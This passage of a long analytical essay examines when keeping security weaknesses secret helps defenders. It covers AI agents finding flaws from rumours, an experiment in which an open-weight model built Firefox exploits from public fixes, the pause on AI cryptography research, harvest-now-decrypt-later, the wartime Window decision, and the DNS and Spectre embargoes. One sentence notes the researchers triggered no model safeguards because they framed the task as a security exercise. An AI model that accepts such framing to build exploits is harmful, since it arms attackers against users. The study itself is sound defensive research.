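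Attempted attacks do not always lead to break-ins, however. By October 26 attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That may have changed by early November, when Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers.

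The October 17 attempt alone does not show how the attacker learned of the flaws. The attacker may have learned of them through a leak or discovered them independently. Ferreira's article gives some reason to take independent discovery seriously, because a small team of maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier. They kept it from the public for those two years, but the bug remained unfixed.

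The leak clearly left defenders less time, but it also warned them. Owners who took their sites offline because of a rumour were safer than if they had known nothing while someone was already attacking. Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. A low number of break-ins in the first week cannot settle that, since either an exaggerated threat or effective precautions could explain it.

### When a rumour is enough

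People who agree to an embargo usually try to hide the details of a flaw and worry less about hiding that it exists. Hiding the details may no longer be enough. In August 2026, AI agents run by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, located a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Madhavapeddy could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch.

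A rumour helps an attacker by narrowing the search. If a program has 200 parts and an AI search of each one costs $500, searching the whole program costs $100,000, but a rumour that names the right part cuts the bill to $500. An attacker who has heard the rumour also knows there is something to find, and so has good reason to try again after a failed search, when others may move on to another program.

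This was one flaw, and an experienced maintainer can probably direct AI agents better than most criminals can, so we can't tell from this case how often a rumour would be enough for attackers. But even occasional success matters, because attackers can follow up many rumours with little effort.

A maintainer may accidentally hint at a finding by asking an odd question in a chat channel. A sudden burst of work on one part of the public code may also attract attention, as happened when outsiders noticed changes to Linux during the embargo on the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. When the PHP team announced a scheduled release, it helped administrators know when to be ready but also alerted attackers that PHP contained something worth finding.

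CISA's warning that large embargoes leak more easily therefore matters more than it used to. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a one in 10,000 chance per day of letting a useful hint slip. If five people keep the secret for 90 days, the chance that a hint gets out is about 4%. With 100 people, it rises to 59%. Shortening the larger group's embargo to 10 days lowers that to about 10%. Agents that can work from vaguer hints raise the daily chance, because more slips become useful to an attacker.

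Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who took Madhavapeddy's experience to mean that existing open-source embargoes appear incompatible with discovery at this speed. Madhavapeddy called for faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). A reader's summary below Schneier's post lists other proposals from Madhavapeddy, including developing fixes in private and having network companies block attacks before the program itself has a patch. According to the same reader, Madhavapeddy also complained that small projects lack access to the best models and asked for the OCaml team to join Project Glasswing.

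### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Even if nobody leaks or rediscovers a flaw, releasing a patch usually reveals it. On July 17, 2026, the developers of WordPress, a program for running websites, released an emergency patch for flaws that let anyone take over a standard installation. Attackers were exploiting them roughly 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The first attempts came before most administrators had read the notice.

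With open-source programs, attackers may not have to wait for the update, because the corrected code often appears in public first. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on this patch gap by the research organisation Epoch AI. For each of six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, the researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, only the information available when that version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

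It succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline copy of the target and run preliminary tests. A real attacker would also have some set-up costs, but could spread them over many attacks.

To break into the most recent versions of Firefox, the model had to combine the flaw revealed by the fix with a second, unpublished flaw that let it get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The researchers expect this to make similar attacks harder in the future. Attackers can reuse a flaw like this with each new flaw that a fix reveals, so repairing it can do more good than repairing most others.

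Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those as well. Ament and colleagues do not treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

The experiment matters for staged release because GLM 5.3 was available to everyone. Building such attacks used to take considerable expertise or special access to a leading model. The researchers triggered no safeguards at any company that provided the model, though they had presented the task as a security exercise. If a developer gives a stronger model only to defenders, they will find and fix more flaws, and each published fix may help an attacker who has only the weaker model and might not have found the original flaw with it.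 Hiding the source code offers limited protection, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out flaws from fixes to Windows, whose code is not public.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes visible just after one update and goes out with the next, it is public for about seven days before users receive it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has five days to use it before the update arrives, and longer against people who install it late. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to release them faster, and to publish fixes separately when attackers could combine the flaws.

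### The dispute over AI and cryptography

A weakness is harder to keep secret when it lies in mathematics, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies began talking with the government that summer. The two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

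The government asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them did, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two anonymous sources told Reuters all three had. The pauses became public around the start of December, but one source said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

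The NSA was also considering stricter rules, according to the same sources. Some people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for such weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

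On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It referred to private disclosures from AI companies. Defenders needed this warning to act, but rival researchers also learned from it that there was something to find. The warning gave so little detail that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an American official told people they did not have to hoard food.

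Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement of December 5 partly to reassure people. They wrote that their findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had tightened security around their most capable models, and they withheld the methods and exact dates of the discoveries. They did not announce a pause. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about such research.

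The companies said they had found weaknesses "separately", but did not say whether they had found the same ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre referred to a single discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. If both companies found it, one rediscovered what its competitor had already found, apparently within months. If they found different weaknesses, a third developer with similar models could still plausibly find one of them.

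People who favour a pause tend to worry that the secret will be stolen, while people who oppose it tend to worry that others will discover it independently. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. A pause helps against theft because nobody can steal research that hasn't been done. But it also prevents American researchers from learning how serious the weaknesses are, and it doesn't stop a foreign laboratory from doing the mathematics itself. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

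The downside of waiting depends on how close others are. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That gap between models in general may not hold for a specialised field like cryptography, but if it did and Chinese researchers kept working, a two-month pause would use up about two thirds of the lead. The other source said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

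Goldwasser accepts secrecy about a discovery but opposes slowing the research. She welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers care over disclosure essential when people need time to assess and respond to a weakness. But people trust encryption methods because they have survived determined attempts to break them, so less research would give defenders less reason to trust the methods they use. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Her article declares that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

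Her argument is more persuasive against a long pause than against a short one. Discoveries may eventually spread everywhere, but a secret that lasts a year could still give many organisations time to change their encryption. The 2017 studies give a range for how long software flaws stay secret, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for mathematical weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and neither the NSA nor its critics can say whether such weaknesses will stay secret until then.

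## What do attackers do while they wait?

Attackers may still gain from a weakness in encryption even if it stays secret until everyone has switched to a new method. An eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once that becomes possible. Other attackers use a delay to build the withheld capability themselves, as Germany did in the Second World War while Britain held back a simple device for blinding radar. Both cases concern the second of the four conditions, that attackers gain less from the wait than defenders do.

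### Recording now to decrypt later

When a customer opens a bank's website, the customer's computer and the bank's have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on math problems that are easy to state but extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. They then use the key to encrypt the customer's data with a faster method, called symmetric encryption. A quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly if engineers made it large and reliable enough. Mosca (2015) warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that such machines would break the public-key methods in use and significantly weaken the symmetric ones.

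An eavesdropper who taps a cable today can copy both the encrypted data and the messages that set up the key. With a quantum computer, the eavesdropper could later work out the key from those messages and decrypt the data. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the American standards agency NIST, has an entry on it. Harvesting requires only access to the traffic and somewhere to store it.

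*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) explains the danger to general readers by comparing the quantum computer to a universal lock pick, and argues that people would want new locks before burglars could try it. New locks protect whatever is still in the house, but a recorded message is like a locked safe that the burglar has already carried off, so the owner can no longer change its lock.

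A Federal Reserve research note from September 2025 concluded that even if a cryptocurrency network successfully adopts new encryption, its earlier transactions stay vulnerable because anyone could have collected them before the change (Quartz, 2026).

AlgeriaTech News reports that state-sponsored groups are already collecting companies' encrypted data. The scale is hard to check, because copying traffic leaves few traces and victims notice nothing until someone can decrypt the data.

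### Mosca's inequality

Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is starting early enough. In the version given by Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, a security company's explanation, *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years the organisation needs to upgrade its encryption, and *Z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old method. The organisation is in trouble if

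*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

The last message that the organisation sends before it finishes upgrading will go out *Y* years from now under the old encryption and has to stay secret for another *X* years. If the machine arrives within those *X* + *Y* years, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose the machine arrives in 2034, eight years from now. A shop needs four years to upgrade, and the card details it sends become worthless when the cards expire, within three years. The total is seven years, which is less than eight, so the shop passes. It sends its last vulnerable payment in 2030, and that card expires by 2033, before the machine arrives.

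A hospital also needs four years to upgrade, but its patients' records must stay secret for 25. The total is 29 years, so the hospital fails by 21 years. It finishes upgrading in 2030, four years before the machine exists, so it would not be exposed if attackers could only attack live traffic. But a record sent in 2030, before the upgrade is complete, should stay secret until 2055, and an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read it from 2034.

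To protect every record, the hospital would have had to finish by 2009, 25 years before the machine's arrival. That was impossible because the replacement standards did not exist yet. The hospital can still reduce the damage, since each year sooner it finishes protects another year of records from the eavesdropper.

A delay to the quantum computer would help the hospital only if the hospital kept to its schedule for replacing its encryption. Suppose the eavesdropper began recording in 2020, the hospital is due to finish in 2030, and the computer is due in 2034. The eavesdropper could then read ten years of records in 2034. If the computer slips to 2036 and the hospital still finishes in 2030, the eavesdropper gets the same ten years of records two years later. If the hospital responds to the delay by slowing down and finishes in 2032, the eavesdropper gets twelve years of records, all still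 sensitive in 2036.

The test requires a value for *Z*, which nobody knows. In April 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key method by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031, according to Utimaco. Those odds can be used to estimate an organisation's risk of failing the test. An organisation whose *X* and *Y* totalled 11 years in 2015 had a one in seven chance of failing, and one whose total was 16 years had an even chance.

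### How far has the replacement got?

NIST asked for new algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or that a software update is genuine. All three run on ordinary computers, so organisations can install them long before anyone has a quantum computer that can break the algorithms they replace.

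Governments have set dates for migrating to post-quantum cryptography. The table takes the deadlines in an American executive order from Palo Alto Networks' *NIST and PQC Readiness*, NIST's dates from Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and three other dates from TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* (2026). RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the main public-key methods in use today.

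| Who set the date | What should happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14412 | Federal agencies submit migration plans | October 2026 |
| Google | Completes its own migration | 2029 |
| NIST | Advises against RSA and elliptic curves | 2030 |
| US executive order 14412 | The most important federal systems use new key agreement | End of 2030 |
| US executive order 14412 | The same systems use new signatures | End of 2031 |
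| G7 | Migration | 2034 |
| NIST | No longer allows RSA and elliptic curves | 2035 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Migration | 2035 |

The executive order calls for replacing key agreement a year before signatures, which makes sense if the worry is that attackers are recording encrypted messages to read later. An attacker who breaks an old key agreement can read the messages it protected. Learning to forge signatures in 2034 would let an attacker impersonate people from then on, but not trick a computer into accepting a false update in 2028. Signatures therefore need replacing before the quantum computer arrives, and key agreement needs replacing earlier still, by as many years as the secrets must last.

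By that measure the official dates are late for long-lived secrets. If the machine arrives in 2034, a system that only just meets the end-of-2030 deadline fully protects only secrets that need to last no more than three or four years. An organisation that works to a 2035 date would still be sending some traffic the machine could decrypt after it exists.

However, Ivezic's *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (2026), which covers 24 jurisdictions, finds that regulators keep setting earlier milestones. NIST has also finalised its migration roadmap, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026).

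Progress so far is very uneven. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that 65% of its traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to AlgeriaTech News. About a quarter of the internet flows through Cloudflare, one of its executives says in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026). The company began exploring such encryption in 2017 and wanted to change the default for the whole internet. When a few browser makers and network companies change a default, millions of users get the protection without doing anything.

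Website traffic is easier to upgrade than an organisation's internal databases, old machines and private links, which browser updates don't change. According to AlgeriaTech News, an organisation needs 6 to 18 months to list where it uses encryption before it can begin the upgrade. *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reported in September that many businesses had not prepared and that experts had begun to talk about limiting the damage. The research organisation MITRE found that products with the new key agreement were shipping while signatures lagged, which is the better order for protecting against recording (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

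AlgeriaTech News reports that experts' median estimate for a quantum computer able to break the encryption is 2034. In 2015, Mosca gave even odds for 2031. But estimates of the hardware needed to break RSA with a common key length have fallen from 20 million physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, to possibly under 100,000 in research from 2025 and 2026. Better methods, as well as better machines, could therefore let attackers read the traffic they have recorded sooner. Attackers could also use a different kind of weakness, perhaps including the mathematical ones that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

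### Strips of foil that blinded radar

Eavesdroppers on the internet collect encrypted data now so that they can decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. In the early 1940s, Britain and Germany both already had chaff, strips of foil that confuse radar, and each kept it secret from the other.

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. A metal strip half as long as the wavelength resonates with the signal and sends back a strong echo, as the British physicist R. V. Jones explained in a passage quoted by Salem Press. The German Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns, used a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so British researchers settled on 27-centimetre strips of paper backed with aluminium foil. Bombers could drop bundles of these strips, which the British called Window, to fill the sky with false echoes that hid the real aircraft.

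Before the war, Jones, who later ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, had warned the physicist Frederick Lindemann that hanging wires might fool radar, according to *People, ideas, machines VII*, Cummings's notes on Jones's memoir. Joan Curran, a researcher at Britain's radar establishment, worked out a practical version of the idea in early 1942. That April, the Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, agreed to let Bomber Command use it.

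Then Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell and Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips would also confuse the radar sets carried by night fighters. If the Germans copied the strips, British fighters would struggle to find their bombers, and Germany might start a new Blitz. The Chiefs of Staff withdrew their permission.

By then Window was so close to use that airmen were gossiping about it, and it had inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed completely.

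Sir Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, shared Cherwell's fear. In October 1942 British air intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle, and Sir Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, argued that there was nothing left to protect and that the bombers should use Window at once. But Tizard did not attend the meeting that November to decide the matter. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, sent a deputy who did not press for Window and suggested that flying in dense formations already disrupted the German defences well enough. Those present postponed the decision again.

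### What each side did in the meantime

Britain's night defences improved during the delay. Fighter Command received new radar sets that used much shorter wavelengths, and its planners expected these to work despite German foil. The sets would probably have arrived on the same dates if Britain had used Window in 1942, so the delay gave the defence time to improve without slowing the new radar.

The German bomber force also weakened. In March 1943 the Air Ministry thought Germany could send 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England in a maximum effort. By June it had halved that estimate.

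Germany was meanwhile studying its own version, which it called Düppel. *Düppel considerations*, an archive's web page, reproduces dates from a wartime German document. In January 1942 a conference of professors discussed how to counter foil. On October 29 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate countermeasures, and in December Hans Plendl, a senior radio scientist, was assigned to start developing them. A January 1943 report from a test centre recommended investigating a method based on the Doppler effect. Foil slows almost as soon as it leaves an aircraft, so a radar that measures speed can distinguish the two.

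Cummings's notes give a different impression of the German effort. German trials in 1942 were so disastrous for radar that Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, ordered the reports destroyed and forbade further discussion, in case Britain found out. The German document lists much later work, so the ban cannot have stopped everything, but it may have slowed progress because engineers cannot easily fix a weakness they are not allowed to discuss.

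Both sides therefore knew how to blind the other's radar and held back for the same reason. German leaders feared that Britain would reply in kind, just as Cherwell feared that Germany would. This weakens Tizard's argument a little, because the delay was meant both to keep the secret and to avoid giving Germany a reason to use what it already had. The second purpose still applied after the discovery that the secret was out.

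But waiting was doing more and more harm. In March 1943 the Air Staff calculated that Window would save 35% of the aircraft that German defences were shooting down. An Air Ministry conference on April 2 recommended starting on May 1, but it also learned that the factories had made too few strips, and in the wrong size. An automatic launcher was 18 months away, so someone in each crew would have to push the bundles out by hand. Britain had permission to use Window in April 1942, but a year later it still lacked suitable supplies for a large campaign. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed the start until after the invasion of Sicily.

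Churchill finally took responsibility for the decision at a meeting on July 15. Herbert Morrison, the minister in charge of civil defence, still worried about German raids on people who had already suffered so much in 1940 and 1941. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended".

### Hamburg

On the night of July 24, 1943, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg. Each dropped a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute, according to TracesOfWar. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and British listeners overheard confused exchanges between German pilots and ground controllers. Only 12 bombers failed to return.

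Bomber Command had lost 6.1% of its aircraft in the previous six heavy attacks on Hamburg. The table shows its losses in the four big raids with Window.

| Night in 1943 | Bombers sent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | 791 | 1.5% |
| July 27 | 787 | 2.2% |
| July 29 | 777 | 3.5% |
| August 2 | 740 | 4.0% |

At the earlier loss rate, the RAF would have lost about 48 bombers in the first raid, so Window may have saved around 36 that night. A staff estimate sent to Portal two days later gave the number saved as 78, which doesn't follow from the loss rates in that estimate.

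Window protected only aircraft that stayed in the main stream, and during a raid on the town of Remscheid on July 30, many of the 87 Stirling bombers fell behind schedule. Eight of the Stirlings (9%) failed to return, compared with 7 of the other 186 aircraft (4%). Stirlings also flew lower than other heavy bombers, so losing Window's protection cannot explain the whole difference.

The advantage shrank within days. By the second Hamburg raid, German controllers had stopped trying to direct fighters to individual bombers and were broadcasting a running commentary on where the whole stream was heading, leaving pilots to search by eye. This method was only partly improvised. The Government of Canada's history of the bomber war describes how former bomber pilot Hajo Herrmann was already testing his "Wilde Sau" tactic that spring, with fighters hunting over the target without relying on radar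 guidance.

According to *Düppel considerations*, German engineers demonstrated a technical fix, a Doppler device, on August 10, 17 days after the first raid. A month later they showed an improved version along with Nürnberg, which the glossary in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* describes as a modification to reduce the effect of Window on the Würzburg. They could hardly have done this so fast if they had started from nothing in July. The months of warning had given Germany a design, but its gun crews had no working device when the first raid came.

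Over a longer period the measured benefit is modest. Bomber Command lost 4.7% of the aircraft it sent on major raids in the Battle of the Ruhr, which ended just before Hamburg, and 4.1% from then until mid-November. Damage to aircraft that got home fell more sharply, from 11.5% to 6.6%. Many of the later targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr, so these figures may exaggerate Window's effect, but they also hide some of it because the bombers flew deeper into Germany and losses had already been rising.

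The four Hamburg raids, together with smaller American ones, killed more than 40,000 civilians. British planners had weighed Window by its likely effects on their own crews and cities. For the people of Hamburg, Britain was the attacker, and German defences could have used its delay in using Window to prepare.

### Did the delay help Britain?

Historians who think the delay led to needless crew losses have a strong case. They point out that the German bomber force was already much weaker than Britain's in 1942 and shrinking, so there was little real threat of retaliation. Between April 1 and July 14, 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. Portal, working from slightly different totals, thought that if both sides had used foil in those months, Britain might have saved 230 bombers with their crews and Germany 16. A heavy bomber usually carried seven men, so Britain might have saved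 up to about 1,600 airmen, although some who were shot down survived as prisoners.

Portal's number is probably too high. It depends on Window preventing about a third of losses every month, but the effect at Hamburg faded within nine nights. If losses had fallen by 13%, as they did between the Ruhr campaign and the one after it, Window would have saved closer to 90 bombers. That is still more than three times as many aircraft as Germany lost over the whole period.

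The delay had some advantages, too. Window worked best as a surprise, and in July 1943 Bomber Command used that surprise to send more than 700 aircraft to the same city four times in ten nights. Its striking power had grown greatly that year, so using Window in 1942 would have used up the surprise while the force was weaker. Foil was also a danger to unprepared defences. German bombers used Düppel against Allied radar in the successful raid on Bari, Italy, in December 1943.

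Over England, though, the feared retaliation had little effect. German bombers first dropped Düppel there on the night of October 7, 1943, about eleven weeks after Hamburg, and used it again in raids on London in early 1944. British fighters often found them anyway. The small size of the German force probably explains the limited effect better than British radar does, and the force would also have been small if Britain had acted in the spring.

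The first months of the delay are therefore easier to justify than the last. In the spring of 1942 Britain had reason to fear for its night fighters and did not know how much Germany knew. Harris later wrote that he had been certain in 1942 that it was time to end the delay, but he was not at the November meeting to say so. After that winter the defence had little more to gain from waiting, and Bomber Command was losing crews because of it.

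### Stockpiling, building and waiting

A delay's effect depends on which of these things an attacker does. Suppose a government keeps a code-breaking machine to itself for 12 months, and defenders finish replacing the old encryption at the end of that time.

An attacker who only waits gains nothing from those 12 months. By the time the machine is available, the old encryption is gone, and the delay has worked as its supporters hoped. Petty criminals with no laboratory and no intercepted traffic are in this position.

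If the government holds back for twelve months and an attacker builds its own machine in four, that attacker can read live traffic for the remaining eight. The government's restraint may still keep the capability from everyone else, unless the attacker sells it.

An attacker who stockpiles encrypted messages can't read them until the machine is available, but can then read 12 months of them. Defenders who met their deadline have protected only the messages they send afterwards. A longer delay helps protect the recorded messages only if the secrets in them expire before the machine is available.

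Germany had Düppel, its own version of Window, but chose not to use it over England until Britain had used Window. British restraint may therefore have postponed a German attack that British secrecy could not have prevented. Such restraint works only against an opponent who has something to lose from retaliation, and Germany had cities within range of hundreds of bombers. An eavesdropper with a store of recorded messages risks much less by reading them, and can often do so without the victim finding out.

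## Why do defenders often fail to use the time?

A delay protects people only if defenders use it. A company that finds a flaw in its own website can often repair it the same day. If the flaw is in products from 100 companies, those companies have to coordinate the repair, sometimes with competitors and without telling most of their own staff why. Even a company that could act alone may have little reason to hurry. The third condition, that defenders can act together, can fail for either reason.

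### What a joint repair requires

Someone first has to find out which products have the flaw, which is hard to do without describing it. The companies that make those products then have to agree on a fix and test it, because a hasty patch may leave the flaw open or create another one. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, has seen both happen. The companies should also release their patches on the same day, since the first patch may show attackers how to break into products that are still unpatched. Companies that finish early therefore have to wait for the slowest one, and all of them have to keep the flaw secret until then.

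Each organisation that learns of a vulnerability before publication can protect its own users, but it also adds people who might leak the secret. Suppose ten large companies make the software on 80% of the affected machines and 140 small companies make the rest. A leak before the patches are ready exposes every machine, while publication without an earlier leak exposes only the machines running software from companies that weren't told.

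If each company has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret, telling only the ten leaves 21% of machines exposed on average and telling all 150 leaves 14%, so it is better to tell everyone. If the chance is 0.5%, telling the ten leaves 24% exposed and telling all 150 leaves 53%, so it is better to leave the small companies out. AI agents that can find a flaw from a rumour, as Madhavapeddy's did, strengthen the case for telling fewer companies because they make small slips more dangerous.

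Project Zero normally reports a flaw only to the company or project that has to write the fix, and it turns down requests from other organisations that the flaw affects. Those organisations have to wait for the public announcement. In Project Zero's experience, sharing reports under embargo makes leaks more likely and patches slower, and there is no consistent rule for who gets included.

### A secret shared with 150 companies

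In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as www.google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed their bank's address to a fake site, and Schneier on Security's *The DNS Vulnerability* says they would have no way to tell the difference.

When a name server doesn't have an address, it sends a query to another server and stores the answer. The query carries one of 65,536 possible identification numbers, and the name server accepts the first answer with the right number. An attacker can send forged answers and try to guess it. Before Kaminsky's discovery, an attacker who guessed wrong had to wait, because the name server had stored the true address and stopped sending queries for it. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking about a new, made-up name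 each time, such as xq7.bank.com. Each query gave the attacker another chance, and a successful forgery could include a false address for the bank itself.

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected products from many companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Sun, according to Internet News' *DNS at Risk From Multivendor Cache Poisoning*. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) describes how CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, organised the repair. A few people learned of the flaw on March 19, and Kaminsky's findings, a proposed fix and a timetable were presented at a meeting at Microsoft on March 31. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors, the companies and projects that make the software. It first asked them, without giving details, whether they had written their own DNS software, then explained the flaw and the timetable in a second, encrypted message.

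On July 8, the vendors together released patches that sent each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the server, so an attacker had to guess both the port and the identification number. This raised the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to about a billion. It also made every kind of forgery harder, so the patches didn't point to Kaminsky's particular trick. Securosis' *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (2008) called this a strange situation, because a fix usually reveals the flaw.

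Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on August 7, which gave people 30 days to install the patch, but the secret lasted only 13 days. On July 21 another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess at what the flaw was. The security company Matasano, which knew the details, then confirmed the guess on its blog, apparently by accident, according to eWeek. Matasano had prepared a post to publish once the flaw was public, and said it regretted what had happened. CircleID reported that Kaminsky urged people that day to install the patch immediately.

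A public exploit appeared two days after the leak, and CERT/CC had confirmation of real attacks on July 30. Faber monitored how quickly people installed the patch. At first, 62% of the organisations' servers in the data were vulnerable. That share fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points in each later week, then settled at 25% after a month. Neither the leak nor Kaminsky's appeal visibly changed the pace of patching.

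At that pace, more than a third of the servers were still vulnerable when the attacks began. If the secret had lasted until August 7 and attackers had needed the same nine days, 25% would have been vulnerable. The leak therefore exposed roughly one server in ten that the original timetable would have protected. Keeping the secret longer than planned would have protected few others, because by then hardly anyone was still installing the patch.

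Faber concluded that the procedure had worked and that the long wait before the patch had added little risk. CERT/CC was judging its own work, and it could not have seen a careful attacker who already knew of the flaw. But about 150 vendors learned that they had a problem, and the details stayed secret until the patches were out.

### Seven months with Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Google told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, the chips that run programs. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will need next and starts on it early. These guesses leave traces that another program can use to work out secrets. Fortune (2018) described the two resulting attacks. Meltdown let a program on an Intel chip read memory it should not have been able to reach. Spectre was harder to carry out but also worked on chips from AMD and ARM.

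Chip makers cannot easily change chips they have already sold, so operating system makers and cloud companies had to change their own software to work around the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that at least parts of Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known about the flaws since June 2017. WinBuzzer says their embargo was due to end on January 9, 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that a leak forced them to go public on January 3.

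By then the secret had lasted 216 days, more than twice the 90 days Google normally allowed. Even so, Fortune reported on January 4 that there were no patches for Spectre and that Amazon and Google were rushing to apply other patches in their data centres. Many companies outside the group had only just learned that they had something to fix.

The American government was also left out. Companies including Apple, ARM and Google's parent Alphabet told Congress in letters that Intel had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, until the flaws were public, according to ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. The government learned of the flaws when everyone else did, so none of the other six companies had told it either. Google, which had found the flaws, could have told the government at any time. When several companies share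 a secret, each can assume that another will warn outsiders.

On January 24, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of all seven companies. Their nine questions included why the companies had imposed an embargo, which of them had proposed it, and whether they had considered the risks to American infrastructure or the risks of waiting. The committee leaders also asked whether more companies should have known, according to GeekWire. They accepted that publishing too early could help attackers, but said the case showed a need for "additional scrutiny" of disclosures that involve many companies.

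The chairmen of the House committee and the Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to CERT/CC as well. They were concerned that imprecise language could give companies and users a false sense of security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

| | DNS flaw | Spectre and Meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Known insiders | About 150 vendors | Seven large companies |
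| Days from first report to announcement | 111 | 216 |
| Patches on the day of the announcement | Many vendors at once | Some, but none for Spectre |
| What came out early | The details, 17 days early | The whole story, 6 days early |

The DNS group kept its secret until the patches were ready, but the chip makers' group did not, even though it was smaller. The chip makers had to keep quiet for almost twice as long, and some of the work took place in public, where outsiders noticed the changes to Linux. DNS was also easier to repair, because every vendor could make much the same small change. A small group may therefore fail to keep a secret when the repair is slow and visible.

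### Why a vendor with unlimited time patches late

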